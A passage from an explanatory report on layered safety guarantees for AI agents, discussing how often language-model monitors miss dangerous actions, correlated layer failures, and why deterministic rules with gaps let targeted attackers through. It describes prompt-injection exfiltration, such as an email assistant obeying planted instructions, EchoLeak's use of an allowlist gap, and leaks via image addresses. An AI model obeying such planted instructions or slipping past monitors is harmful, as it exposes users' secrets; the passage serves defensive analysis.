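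When the model changes, the company has to repeat its measurements. In Yang's tests, one version of Claude Sonnet missed 17% of dangerous actions, while an earlier version missed 4% but raised many more false alarms. The company may not notice the change. When Yang sent 112 batches to Claude Opus 5, the service used Opus 4.8 for 50 of them, and for 36 of those the only sign was the model name recorded in the log.

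Conditions can also drift from those in the contract. Under an ordinary contract, any violation of the assumption cancels the guarantee. Bensalem and colleagues want small violations to weaken it only slightly, but this requires a way to measure how far one plan is from another. Such a measure is easy to define for speeds and distances but hard for language, because adding the word "not" to a plan barely changes its text but completely changes its meaning.

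Layers that rely on the same language model may fail together. Bensalem and colleagues say this makes their estimates too pessimistic. That is right when the layers guard different properties, but when they guard the same property, multiplying probabilities gives an estimate that is too optimistic. Their partial remedy, which applies in both cases, is to base at least one layer on something other than a language model, such as a physical model of how the robot moves.

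The proposal covers only one agent at a time. For teams of agents, Bensalem and colleagues suggest another layer that traces each instruction back to an authorised person, much as multi-CaMeL separates instructions from data in the messages between agents.

### What a deterministic layer changes

If a deterministic layer's rule is correct, the software always applies it and the layer receives accurate information, its miss rate for the property it guards is zero. Where several layers guard that property, the product of their miss rates is also zero, however weak the other layers are and however closely their failures are correlated. Where layers guard different properties, the deterministic layer's term in the sum of risks is zero. The attacker's chance of getting past this layer also stays at zero over repeated attempts.

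If the rule has a gap, the layer fails the same way every time, and its success rate is below 100%. Averaging over the cases that the rule covers and those it doesn't is reasonable for accidents, but an attacker will use only the cases it doesn't cover.

Suppose the email assistant's software blocks 98% of the ways to send a file to a stranger, and the model follows 5% of planted instructions. If attackers picked their methods at random, 0.1% of attacks would succeed. An attacker who knows an unblocked method succeeds 5% of the time, because the model is effectively the only defense left, and can try again after a failure. EchoLeak used a gap of this kind in Copilot's list of approved domains.

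A gap can also be much larger in one area than on average. Yang's program missed about 6% of dangerous actions in the two collections its developers had used to improve it. In a third collection, which covered areas such as cloud services and software supply chains, it missed 52.9%. On actions like these, it would let through about half of what its partner layer missed, even if the two layers failed independently.

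Finally, a rule may be certain only because it guards a narrower property than the company needs. The output filter that Deep and colleagues tested guaranteed only that the chatbot would not print the secrets word for word. A recipient allowlist can guarantee that the assistant emails only approved addresses, but keeping the price agreements from a stranger also requires that no approved recipient forwards them and that no image address carries them out. Each of those requirements needs its own term in the calculation.
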